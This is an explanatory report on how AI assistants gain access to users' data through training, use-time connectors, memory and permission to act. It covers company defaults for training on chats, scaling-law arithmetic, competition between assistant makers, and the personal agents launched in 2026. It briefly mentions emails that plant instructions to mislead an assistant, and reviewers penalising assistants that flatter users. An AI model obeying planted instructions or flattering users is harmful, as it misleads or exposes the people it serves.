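# Why developers expand the data their AI systems can access, and the safety consequences

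## The ways an AI system gets access to data

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT use data at two stages. Developers first build a model from large collections of text, images and recordings. The finished system then takes in more data while it works, such as a web page or a user's email. Developers now train models on more data than before, and they have connected their assistants to people's mailboxes, files, bank accounts and screens. According to Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, an analysis of an earlier OpenAI agent, such services become more useful as they gain access to more and better data.

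Wider access also changes what can go wrong. An outsider can plant instructions in an email that an assistant will later read. Knowledge of a person's worries and habits can be used to manipulate them. A system with broad access to someone's files can disclose or alter information that nobody asked it to handle. The likelihood and severity of these harms depend a good deal on how the system got the data.

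### Models, context windows and agents

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the developer runs the model over existing text and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the sum −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to what people wrote. Further rounds of training use example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. In an ordinary chat product, the parameters then stay fixed while people use it, so they retain nothing from an email the model processes during that use.

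Anything else that affects an answer must be in the context window, the limited amount of material the model can process at one time. The window contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the surrounding software has fetched.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, over several steps, towards a goal. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* uses "orchestrator" for the program that plans these steps and chooses the tools. Typically, the model writes a structured request, such as a search of a mailbox for messages from a hospital. The orchestrator sends the request to the mail service with a credential the user has granted, and puts the results into the context window. The model then writes its next request, and the loop runs until the task is finished. The link to the mail service is called a connector. Many connectors follow the Model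 Context Protocol, a technical standard that New America compares to a USB-C plug because one design fits many services.

From the model's side, then, data has two ways in, the parameters and the context window. That division is too coarse for the people whose data it is. Text in the window may come from a live mailbox or from notes that the system stored months ago, and an agent can send information out as well as take it in. It is more useful to separate four routes:

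- training data, from which a model's parameters are learned;
- access at use time, which covers what a deployed system can read while it works;
- memory, information about a user that a system stores and brings into later conversations;
- permission to act in an account, for example to send mail or change a calendar.

### One email on four routes

Suppose a hospital emails a patient to say that her cardiology appointment is on Thursday at 9.40 and that her daughter, whom she named as her escort, should come with her. The patient has connected her Gmail account to ChatGPT.

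On Monday she asks ChatGPT what her week looks like. The connector searches her account, and the software copies the hospital's message into the context window, which is an example of access at use time. OpenAI says an ordinary connection of this kind does not automatically create a synced index of the account, so the mailbox stays with Google and OpenAI receives what the request calls for. Google still has the original message, and OpenAI now has whatever part of it the conversation retains.

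That copy lasts as long as the chat does. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Disconnecting Gmail prevents further reading but doesn't delete old chats or the mail data in them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company deletes activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. If Google's human reviewers have examined a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity.

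The daughter and the hospital's staff had no part in the decision to connect the mailbox. Google acknowledges in its notice that it has to process personal data about other people to summarise an email from a named contact. An AI system can also send information out during the same conversation. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an app, it may send relevant parts of the conversation to the app's provider, which handles them under its own terms. ChatGPT may also use details from the conversation in a web search, although some connected sources restrict this. If the patient asks about parking near the hospital, the search query might reveal something about the appointment.

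Memory makes the information available in later conversations. If the patient has the feature on, ChatGPT may remember from the exchange that she sees a cardiologist, and use this weeks later when she asks for an exercise plan. It is hard to predict whether this will happen, because OpenAI says that some app calls and sensitive sources block new memories. Since June 2026, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), ChatGPT on that plan has drawn on relevant context from past chats as well as on details that users saved by hand. Users can review a memory summary, but OpenAI cautions that it may not include everything ChatGPT can remember or refer to, so the patient cannot use it to rule out that ChatGPT has kept this detail.

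OpenAI holds this store in her account with its own controls, so disconnecting Gmail does not delete memories. To remove the appointment from ChatGPT, she would have to delete the chat and the memory and then disconnect Gmail, since ChatGPT could otherwise fetch the same email again. OpenAI may also share relevant memories with an outside app that ChatGPT is using, where its rules permit. New America gives an example of an assistant reusing information for a different purpose. A user asks it to find a physical therapist, and later, while the user applies for disability accommodations, it draws on that request to recommend insurance coverage.

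The patient may also give ChatGPT permission to act. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, with conditions on the sender or subject. She could set one up so that whenever the hospital emails her, ChatGPT adds the appointment to her calendar and asks her manager for the morning off. The task would keep working while she is away from her desk, until she pauses or deletes it or disconnects the account. Withdrawing permission prevents further actions but doesn't retract a message already sent to her manager. Broader permissions increase the possible effects. OpenAI warns that once a user has signed ChatGPT's agent in to websites or enabled apps, it can share files and modify account settings.

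The appointment can also end up in training data indirectly. OpenAI says that it does not train its generalised models on data directly from connected Google apps, except for conversations the user submits as feedback, material she copies or uploads, and material included in ChatGPT's response. The last exception covers the most ordinary case, because any useful answer about her week will repeat the appointment. If she has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may train on the sentence that ChatGPT wrote from the hospital's email, though not on the email itself. If she has turned the setting off, OpenAI does not use the app data, even where it appears in a chat.

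Withdrawal achieves least on this route. The developer holds both the collected data and the parameters. The patient can change the setting to keep later chats out, but deleting a chat does not remove it from the collected data if OpenAI has already de-identified it for this purpose. A finished model also contains no record that someone could look up and erase, because training spreads each example's influence over a great many parameters and mixes it with the influence of every other example. Those parameters last as long as the model is in use. The people affected include everyone named in the text and, to a lesser degree, everyone who uses the model. Many of the people in training data never connected an account, because developers take much of their material from the public web. A hospital's staff page, for example, may name the same cardiologist.

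### What a company collects and what its model reads

In the example so far, the developer got a copy of the email each time a model read it, but a model can read data without its developer getting a copy. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes Apple's approach, in which the user's device handles the requests it can and heavier requests go to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system uses the data only to fulfil the request and does not make the content accessible to Apple. An assistant of this kind could read the whole mailbox while its maker collected almost nothing from it. Axios notes that the approach can limit how much of a user's history Apple can keep for later personalisation. The protection ends when the user sends a request on to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

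A company can also collect data that the model doesn't need for its task. Google lists crash reports, device identifiers and performance metrics among the data it collects through Gemini, and a model needs none of these to find an appointment. The patient's privacy depends on how much the company collects and keeps. The risk that a hostile email misleads the assistant depends instead on how much the model reads and what it can then do, so a model running on the patient's own phone could be misled by the same email.

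Computer History, an optional ChatGPT feature for Macs that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, lies between these cases. It records interaction events from the apps and websites that a user selects, but does not capture screenshots, screen recordings or sound. Its predecessor, Chronicle, did use screenshots (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). The feature is off by default and works only when ChatGPT's memory is on.

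MacStories traced the data through the system. The Mac stores the event files, which OpenAI says are deleted after 48 hours. In the meantime Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, uses them in a temporary session to write plain-text memory files, which are also stored on the Mac. When a user's question draws on those memory files, their contents go to OpenAI as part of the prompt. If the patient includes her mail program among the sources, something about her appointment may enter a memory file without any connector. In *Using your computer and browser*, OpenAI tells users to pause collection for sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed.

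### The personal agents of autumn 2026

Computer History logs what a person does at a computer, so it has little to record while she is away. By October 2026, four companies were offering or testing personal agents that keep working when the user is away. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, and The Indian Express reports on Anthropic's Claude Duet.

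| Agent | What it can reach | What runs while the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI) | More than 4,000 applications, as well as files and the web | Assigned projects, on the agent's own cloud computer |
| Muse (Meta) | Websites and applications, through its own browser and within permissions that the user sets | Tasks on a dedicated virtual machine, after the user closes the app |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Google services such as Gmail, Docs and Sheets | Background work in Google's cloud, even with the user's device switched off |
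| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | More than 6,000 external apps, with email and calendar at the centre | Checks of the user's accounts every few hours, a morning briefing, and tasks on a virtual machine |

All four run on the company's computers because, according to Shivam, an agent that works continuously needs somewhere to run software, store files and keep its state between sessions. This also puts more of the user's data on those computers. A browser on the user's laptop keeps its login cookies on the laptop, but Google says the data it collects from Gemini's remote browser includes cookies with website authentication information and screen captures.

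The application counts are a poor measure of access. They include every service in a catalogue, but an agent reaches only those its user has connected. They also leave out websites that have no connector, which an agent with a browser can still use. Site owners can object to this. Amazon, for example, blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent and raised concerns about how it handled customers' credentials, which Meta disputed.

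Few people could use the newest agents at first. OpenAI opened Dots to eligible subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Anthropic offered Duet to early testers, with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. Ordinary connectors are available to many more people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), in October 2026 the company began letting free users in the United States link their financial accounts and let users on every plan connect iCloud Mail and Calendar.

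The always-on agents can read data without waiting for a request. With a plain connector, ChatGPT reads the hospital's email because the patient asked about her week. Duet checks her inbox every few hours and chooses which messages to include in the briefing, so her mail can pass through the context window even when she hasn't asked anything. A dot can text its user unprompted, and those texts travel through Linq, an outside messaging company, so another company handles the news of an appointment. How much such an agent reads depends on how much mail arrives rather than how often its user asks for something, and anyone who knows her address can send her mail.

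## Why developers want more data to train on

The agents described above read a person's mail to do work for that person, whereas developers train on people's data to improve a model for everyone.

A common explanation for why developers want users' data is that models improve with more good training data, and developers have already collected much of the limited supply of human writing on the public internet. On this view, private material and conversations with AI systems are the next large source, so developers look for ways to train on them. There is good evidence that more good data improves models, although the gains from quantity alone shrink quickly. It is less clear that a shortage of text explains the interest in conversations, which also contain things that web pages lack.

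### What more data does for a model

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted the results with a formula of a kind known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which is the sum that training reduces, averaged over all the tokens, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The loss has three parts:

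- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the developer adds data.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from experiments. Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−β and leaves the other two unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues put β at 0.28, so a doubling cuts that term by about 18%. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed some of Hoffmann's results from the charts in the original paper, and reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published values fitted those results poorly. They estimated β at 0.366, which makes the cut about 22%.

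The effect on the total loss is much smaller. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, its data term is about 0.16 out of a total loss of 1.94, and doubling the data would lower the total by about 1.5%. The 2024 constants give a smaller data term, about 0.08 out of 1.97, so the same doubling would lower the total by slightly less than 1%. Small drops in loss can still accompany noticeable gains in ability, but each further drop of the same size takes more data than the last. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text on the first estimate of β and between six and seven times as much on the second.

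The formula weights all tokens equally, so it can't show whether a page of medical advice is more useful for training than a page of spam. It also describes only the first stage of training. In later stages, a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model behaves.

### How much public text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text written by humans was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and for training on the same text more than once. They forecast that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on datasets as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

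That period has begun, but the published figures are too incomplete to test the forecast. Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Alibaba's total is around an eighth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the text available, and some of it was generated by other models, so the amount of human text was smaller. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose comparable totals for their newest models. The scaling law does suggest that the supply is tight, because a twelvefold increase from 36 trillion tokens would require about 430 trillion, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate.

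PYMNTS's *Google Expands AI Training to Include User-Uploaded Media to Search Tools* connects Google's 2026 policy change to this shortage of fresh data. A Google spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *Google to save more of your search data for AI training* gave a different explanation, saying the settings help people get more relevant results and revisit earlier searches.

Companies also learned from their users long before anyone worried about running out of text. *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* (Min, 2026) gives the example of Google's reCAPTCHA, which blocked spam by asking people to identify words that computers had struggled to read. Their answers helped to digitise books and newspapers. Google would have reasons to want such data even if text were plentiful, though scarcity may make it more valuable.

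### What conversations contain that web pages lack

Most web text is finished work. Suppose the patient from the earlier example asks ChatGPT for a note to her manager about Thursday morning. She replies that the draft is too long and shouldn't mention the hospital, then accepts the second version. The web has plenty of notes to managers, but it rarely has the request, failed draft, complaint and successful revision in order. Conversations show what people ask for and where the model went wrong. Conversations with coding assistants and agents may also include the steps the system took and whether they worked.

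A small amount of data from customers and contractors can improve a model's answers more than making the model much larger. For the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected prompts, mostly from customers of the company's earlier models, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' answers. The rankings covered roughly 33,000 prompts. In tests, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

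OpenAI now has people review ChatGPT conversations on a larger scale. Cox (*Inside 'Project Lily'*, 2026) reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and criticise the replies. According to *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts* (Tom's Guide), a contractor summarises what the user wanted and then scores four possible replies from 1 to 7.

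Four scored replies give up to six comparisons. The developer usually uses comparisons like these to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The developer fits this model so that the probability of a reviewer preferring reply a to reply b is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). A gap of one point means a 73% chance that the reviewer prefers the higher-scoring reply. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well.

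In this arrangement, the user supplies the task and a paid contractor rates it, which may require knowing something about the user. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI shows reviewers a summary of the user's memories, which can include personal context and sometimes a location. Information that ChatGPT stored to help one person can therefore reach the people helping to train the next model.

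Google's reviewers do similar work on searches. According to *Find & manage Search Services History*, they judge whether a response was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which the company uses to improve its models.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can also make training data without using anyone's chats. They can have a model generate the data, which is then called synthetic data. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the developer's software adjusts the model towards the ones that earn a reward. If a program can check the answers, the developer can produce a very large number of practice problems.

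The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with its R1-Zero model. DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and trained it on problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, using automatic rules to check the results and no worked solutions by people. Training raised the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 71.0%.

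Synthetic text can also stretch the supply of data for the first stage of training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that, with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on the originals, so human writing was still essential.

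These results weaken the argument from scarcity and make users' data less important for problems with checkable answers. They apply less to tasks like writing a note to a manager, because no program can check whether the tone is right. DeepSeek faced the same difficulty with R1, the finished product that followed R1-Zero, so for general requests it went back to reward models based on human preferences.

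Reinforcement learning can also increase the demand for user data, since users can supply the reward. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described how it trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that, in a direct comparison with its previous model, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

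OpenAI's spending suggests that it still valued human judgement in 2026. Contractors on its Project Lily often earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tom's Guide. They mark replies down for flattery, needless emojis and stock phrasing, which are hard to test for automatically. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI has also asked contractors to upload files they produced in past jobs, after removing confidential material, because it wanted the work itself, not a summary. It is unclear from these reports how much OpenAI's models improve as a result, and Anthropic and Google gave no figure for improvement in their own models when they announced their new terms.

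### What the companies preset

Reports of recent policy changes differ on whether users opted in or out, most of all for Anthropic, which had previously trained on consumers' chats only if they enabled this. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, introduced a training setting for the Free, Pro and Max plans that also covers coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, although several other reports give 28 September, and after the deadline they had to choose before continuing. New users choose when they sign up.

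*Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from the Indian accountancy institute ICAI, describes the pop-up window. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Someone who pressed "Accept" and left the switch alone agreed to training. "Not now" only postponed the decision. Everyone had to respond, but refusing took an extra step, which explains why Min calls it an "opt-in ask" while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes a move to opting out.

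Anthropic also keeps data for five years if people allow training and for 30 days if they don't. The change covers only new or resumed chats, and the company says it will not use deleted conversations in future training.

Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reported in May on a new Google setting called Search Services History, which got wide press coverage in July. The setting covers Search, Maps, Translate and several other services. Its Save Media option covers the images, files, audio and video that people upload or record. Google uses the saved history to train generative models, among other purposes.

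According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new history setting copies each person's choice for an older setting, Web & App Activity. Weinstein (2026), in *The most dangerous change in Google's privacy policies newly announced*, quotes a Google notice that Save Media would also be on wherever Web & App Activity was on. Previously, Google saved the images people searched with only if they opted in, since *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity* describes that setting as off by default. As the notice is worded, Google would now save images for people who had kept their search history but never agreed to save images. To stop this, they had to clear the Save Media box or turn the whole history off.

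This can collect more than people mean to search for. 9to5Google's *New Google Search setting saves images and audio you upload* reports that the saved media include screenshots from Circle to Search, a feature for looking up something on a phone's screen. If the patient circles a medical term in the hospital's email, the screenshot might show the rest of the message too. Google says it disconnects the data from the person's account before training, filters out identifying details and asks permission before human reviewers see any media. It keeps training data for up to four years. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* later announced a separate setting that lets people keep their history but refuse training on future activity.

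Users choose whether to connect Gmail or Google Photos to Gemini, but a separate setting, Keep Activity, controls training and is on by default. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says the company does not train generative models directly on a Gmail inbox or photo library. It does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini draws from them to answer a request. When an email is short, such as a hospital's appointment reminder, the summary may be the email itself. Google advises people not to connect apps to its AI Mode search feature if those apps contain confidential information they wouldn't want used for training.

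Project Lily brought existing practice to light and involved no new policy. OpenAI turns on "Improve the model for everyone" by default for personal accounts, so users who have never opened that menu have not chosen the setting. The company removes usernames and filters conversations for names, addresses and similar details, but told Cox that sensitive information can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors help improve its training data and that those on personalisation projects may see certain personal information.

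The table adds the presets for other companies from Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

| Service | Preset for personal accounts | How a user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude | On in the 2025 pop-up for existing users | Turn the switch off, then or later |
| Gemini | On for chats, off for audio and Live recordings | Turn off Keep Activity |
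| Google Search | Same as the earlier Web & App Activity choice | Turn off the history, clear Save Media for uploads, or use the new training control where available |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On for conversation activity, off for voice | Turn off the training setting |
| Grok | On for public posts on X and for chats | Withdraw permission in X's privacy settings |
| Meta AI | On | No way to refuse in the United States; a form for objections in the EU and UK |

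In general, refusing affects only later training, and Engadget notes that companies can still use old chats.

Developers do not take all the data that might help them. A company's contracts and source code would probably make useful training material, yet OpenAI turns training off by default for Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, and Anthropic's 2025 change left out its commercial services. Practices also vary by location. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn was already training on profiles and public posts in the United States before it extended this to the EU, the UK and several other places in 2025. It gave people in the new regions a way to opt out. Developers' interest in data therefore only partly explains what they collect, since customers with more bargaining power and stronger legal protection get different terms.

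### The claim that user data makes models safer

Developers also give safety as a reason for collecting conversations. Anthropic says the data will make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. This is plausible, because a detector has to distinguish a nurse's question about an overdose from a request for help with a poisoning. Real conversations contain many such cases that a test designer might not think of. OpenAI's reviewers also address a recognised safety problem when they penalise replies that flatter users or endorse irrational beliefs.

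Developers can get some of the safety benefit without training on everyone's chats by default. Google says it uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, even when Keep Activity is off. OpenAI continues automated scans for safety violations after a user opts out of training, according to Tom's Guide. Both companies can therefore look for dangerous use in conversations they have agreed not to use for improving their models. Training on a broader set of chats might still produce better detectors, but Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of the gain. Anthropic also says the same data will improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, so it would have a commercial reason to collect the data even if the effect on safety were small.

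## How competition rewards assistants that can see more

A company that never trained a model on its users' data would still have reasons to let its assistant see more of that data. Four incentives matter most:

- usefulness, because an assistant has to read a calendar before it can find a free morning in it;
- data-enabled learning, the improvement of a product through the data its use generates;
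- switching costs, meaning what a user loses by moving to a rival, such as an assistant's accumulated memory;
- advertising, because businesses pay more to reach people who are likely to buy from them.

One connected account can serve all four. If the patient from the earlier example has to move her cardiology appointment, an assistant that can read her calendar can suggest a morning when she is free. She benefits immediately, and the company doesn't need to keep a lasting record. The company also gains no advantage over a rival whose assistant she connects to the same calendar, because data is non-rival, meaning many parties can use it without using it up.

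To learn from its users, make it harder for them to switch to a rival, or target advertising, a company has to keep some of the data its assistant sees. If it studies thousands of rescheduled appointments, it can improve the assistant for everyone. If the assistant remembers that a user prefers mornings and brings her daughter, it gets better for her alone, and a rival would have to learn these details itself. If the company sells advertising, her plans may help it decide which ads to show her.

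### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions for all drivers. A Nest thermostat mostly learns its own household's preferences.

In their model, an incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) compete on price in each period. A customer who chooses firm i gets a product worth s_i + f_i(N_i), where s_i is the product's value without any customer data, N_i is the firm's past experience, and f_i converts that experience into extra value, up to a maximum. N_i counts all the firm's past customers when the firm learns across users, and how often a particular person has used the product before when it learns about that one user.

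The entrant wins if its product without data is better by at least Δ, that is, if s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where

Δ = (1 − δ) Σ δ^j [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next period relative to the present one. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future lead from data, calculated as if each firm won every customer from now on. Δ therefore depends on how fast the entrant could catch up as well as on the size of today's gap.

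Suppose, for example, that δ is 0.9 and that data adds 10 to the value of the incumbent's product, which is the most it can add. Data adds nothing to the entrant's product at first. If the entrant gains 2 per period and catches up after five periods, Δ is about 2.6. If it gains 0.5 per period and catches up after twenty, Δ is about 6.0. In both cases the entrant can win even though its product is worth less in total at first, because it can charge less than cost and recover the money later.

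Many assistants are free, so their makers have less room to cut prices. If both firms charge nothing and learn across users, people compare the products as they are today, and the entrant in the example needs a lead of 10 in everything other than data. If each assistant instead learns about the individual user, the lower threshold still applies, but only if people consider how good each assistant will become once it knows them. Someone trying out a chatbot may not think that far ahead.

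The conditions for winning are otherwise the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more from learning across users. A person who expects to become dependent on a product can demand a better deal before she starts using it, which reduces what the firm earns from learning about her.

To gain a lasting advantage, a company does best to learn both about each user and across users. Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that learning about one user helps a firm keep her but does nothing to attract new customers, whereas learning across users does. An assistant can do both by remembering each person and learning from everyone's corrections. The combination affects people's choices even when the product is free and nothing prevents them from leaving. Each person expects to build up a history with the assistant she picks, so she has a reason to pick the one that other people's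 data will improve most.

Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, use assumptions that fit chatbots more closely: the services are free, users have different tastes and old data loses value. They find a threshold for β, the benefit that users get from each unit of data:

threshold = (v − 1)/D₀ + θ(1 − γ)

Here v is the entrant's quality without data, on a scale where the incumbent's is 1, and D₀ is the incumbent's head start in data. θ is the strength of users' preferences for one service over the other, and γ is the share of the data's value that survives into the next period. With v = 1.1, D₀ = 0.5, θ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7. The entrant's market share grows in every period if β is below 0.7, even if it starts smaller than the incumbent's, while the incumbent's share grows if β is above 0.7. When data keeps 80% of its value instead of half,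 the threshold falls to 0.4, so the incumbent prevails over a wider range of β.

In the 2026 model, Halaburda and colleagues find that more valuable data strengthens the incumbent. They report the opposite result for the version that Hagiu and Wright published in 2023, where more valuable new data lets the entrant catch up sooner. The results differ because the customers in Hagiu and Wright's model are all alike, so they all choose the same firm. Real people prefer different assistants, which favours the 2026 model here. Neither model includes measurements from real assistants, so the models show what to measure but cannot predict which firm will win.

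### A game with two companies

Wider access also adds to the harm when something goes wrong. A simple game shows why companies may choose it anyway. Companies A and B each give their assistant either narrow access, such as the files a user uploads, or broad access to the user's accounts. The profits in the table are illustrative, and A's profit comes first in each pair.

| | B stays narrow | B goes broad |
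|---|---|---|
| A stays narrow | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| A goes broad | 14, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B stays narrow, A earns 14 by going broad and 10 by staying narrow. If B goes broad, A earns 7 by going broad too and 5 by staying narrow. A earns more by going broad whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both go broad and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both stayed narrow.

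The 7 includes only the incident costs that the companies themselves bear. Liability law can make them bear more. Suppose a company with broad access has to pay an extra amount L, whatever its rival does. If its rival has broad access, a company earns more by staying narrow once L is above 2, because 7 − L is then less than 5. If its rival has narrow access, L has to be above 4, so that 14 − L is less than 10. Both companies therefore stay narrow when L is above 4.

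When liability (L) is between 2 and 4, one company chooses broad data access and the other keeps its access narrow. At L = 3, the broad company earns 11 and has no reason to change. The narrow company earns 5 and would earn only 4 if it also chose broad access. Moderate liability could therefore leave the market with only one broad-access assistant.

Users can also change the result, but only if they can switch to another company. Suppose that distrust reduces the profit of the only company with broad access from 14 to 9 and affects nothing else. Two companies with narrow access would then keep it narrow, because 10 is more than 9. Two companies that already had broad access would keep it broad, because 7 is still more than 5. To change that, users would have to reward the first company to narrow its access. If enough of them switched to it to raise its profit from 5 to 8, narrow access would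 be more profitable whatever the other company did.

Repeated competition can support restraint too. Suppose each company stays narrow until the other goes broad, and then goes broad permanently. Staying narrow is worthwhile if 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Each company must also be able to see what the other's assistant can reach, and a newcomer with nothing to lose could upset the arrangement.

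### The agent launches of 2026

The main personal agents appeared within about six weeks of each other. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, OpenAI released Dots on 29 September and Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October. According to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*).

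Shao suggests that Duet may be partly defensive. Without a personal assistant, Anthropic might lose people's daily requests to Meta and OpenAI even if those people preferred Claude. In the game, Anthropic would then be the company that earns 5 because it stayed narrow while its rival went broad. Duet also benefits from the effort of switching, because it draws on memories, skills and connections that subscribers have already set up in Claude and would have to recreate in Dots or Muse.

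The timing alone is weak evidence that the companies were reacting to each other. Google had promoted Gemini Spark at its developer conference earlier in the year, and Anthropic had updated Claude in September to keep working after users closed their laptops. The companies may all have been responding to the same improvements in AI models.

They also did not offer the broadest access they could have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic does not let Duet trade stocks or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval. In November Anthropic began letting some subscribers in the United States connect their bank and card accounts to Claude, but ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026) notes that this access is read-only. Usage quotas limit access too, because continual checks would use up Duet subscribers' quotas much faster than periodic ones. The game treats access as a single choice,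 but a real company can let its assistant read a great deal while restricting what it can do.

Google's ownership of Gmail and Google Calendar did not keep their data from Meta, because users could connect their own accounts to Meta's assistant, Muse. Muse depends on these connections. In *Why Didn't Google Build Muse?*, Siegler (2026) points out that Google runs the largest email service, search engine and smartphone platform, and probably the largest calendar service, yet argues that Meta released the assistant Google should have built long ago.

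A large archive may also lack the data that an agent needs. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said in 2015 that Google had no useful data for this task because Google's archive contained no negotiations between a software agent and a person. Today's general models need less training on each task, so x.ai's records would probably protect it less from competitors now.

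The most common response to Siegler's writing about Muse was some version of "I will never trust Meta with my data". Siegler's readers aren't a representative sample of the public, and the people who refused may not be the ones who signed up. But this distrust didn't prevent Muse from growing quickly, and millions of people connected their accounts to it.

### When the holder of the data refuses

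The game assumes that a company can get broad access just by choosing it, but other businesses hold much of the data and can refuse. Amazon, for example, first asked Meta to keep its Muse assistant away. It then began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in each request, and Amazon says Muse didn't do this. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon also objected to Muse being able to open customers' account pages and purchase histories. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's reply that the credentials go into secure storage and Muse can use them without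 seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta's servers can store a password that the model never reads.

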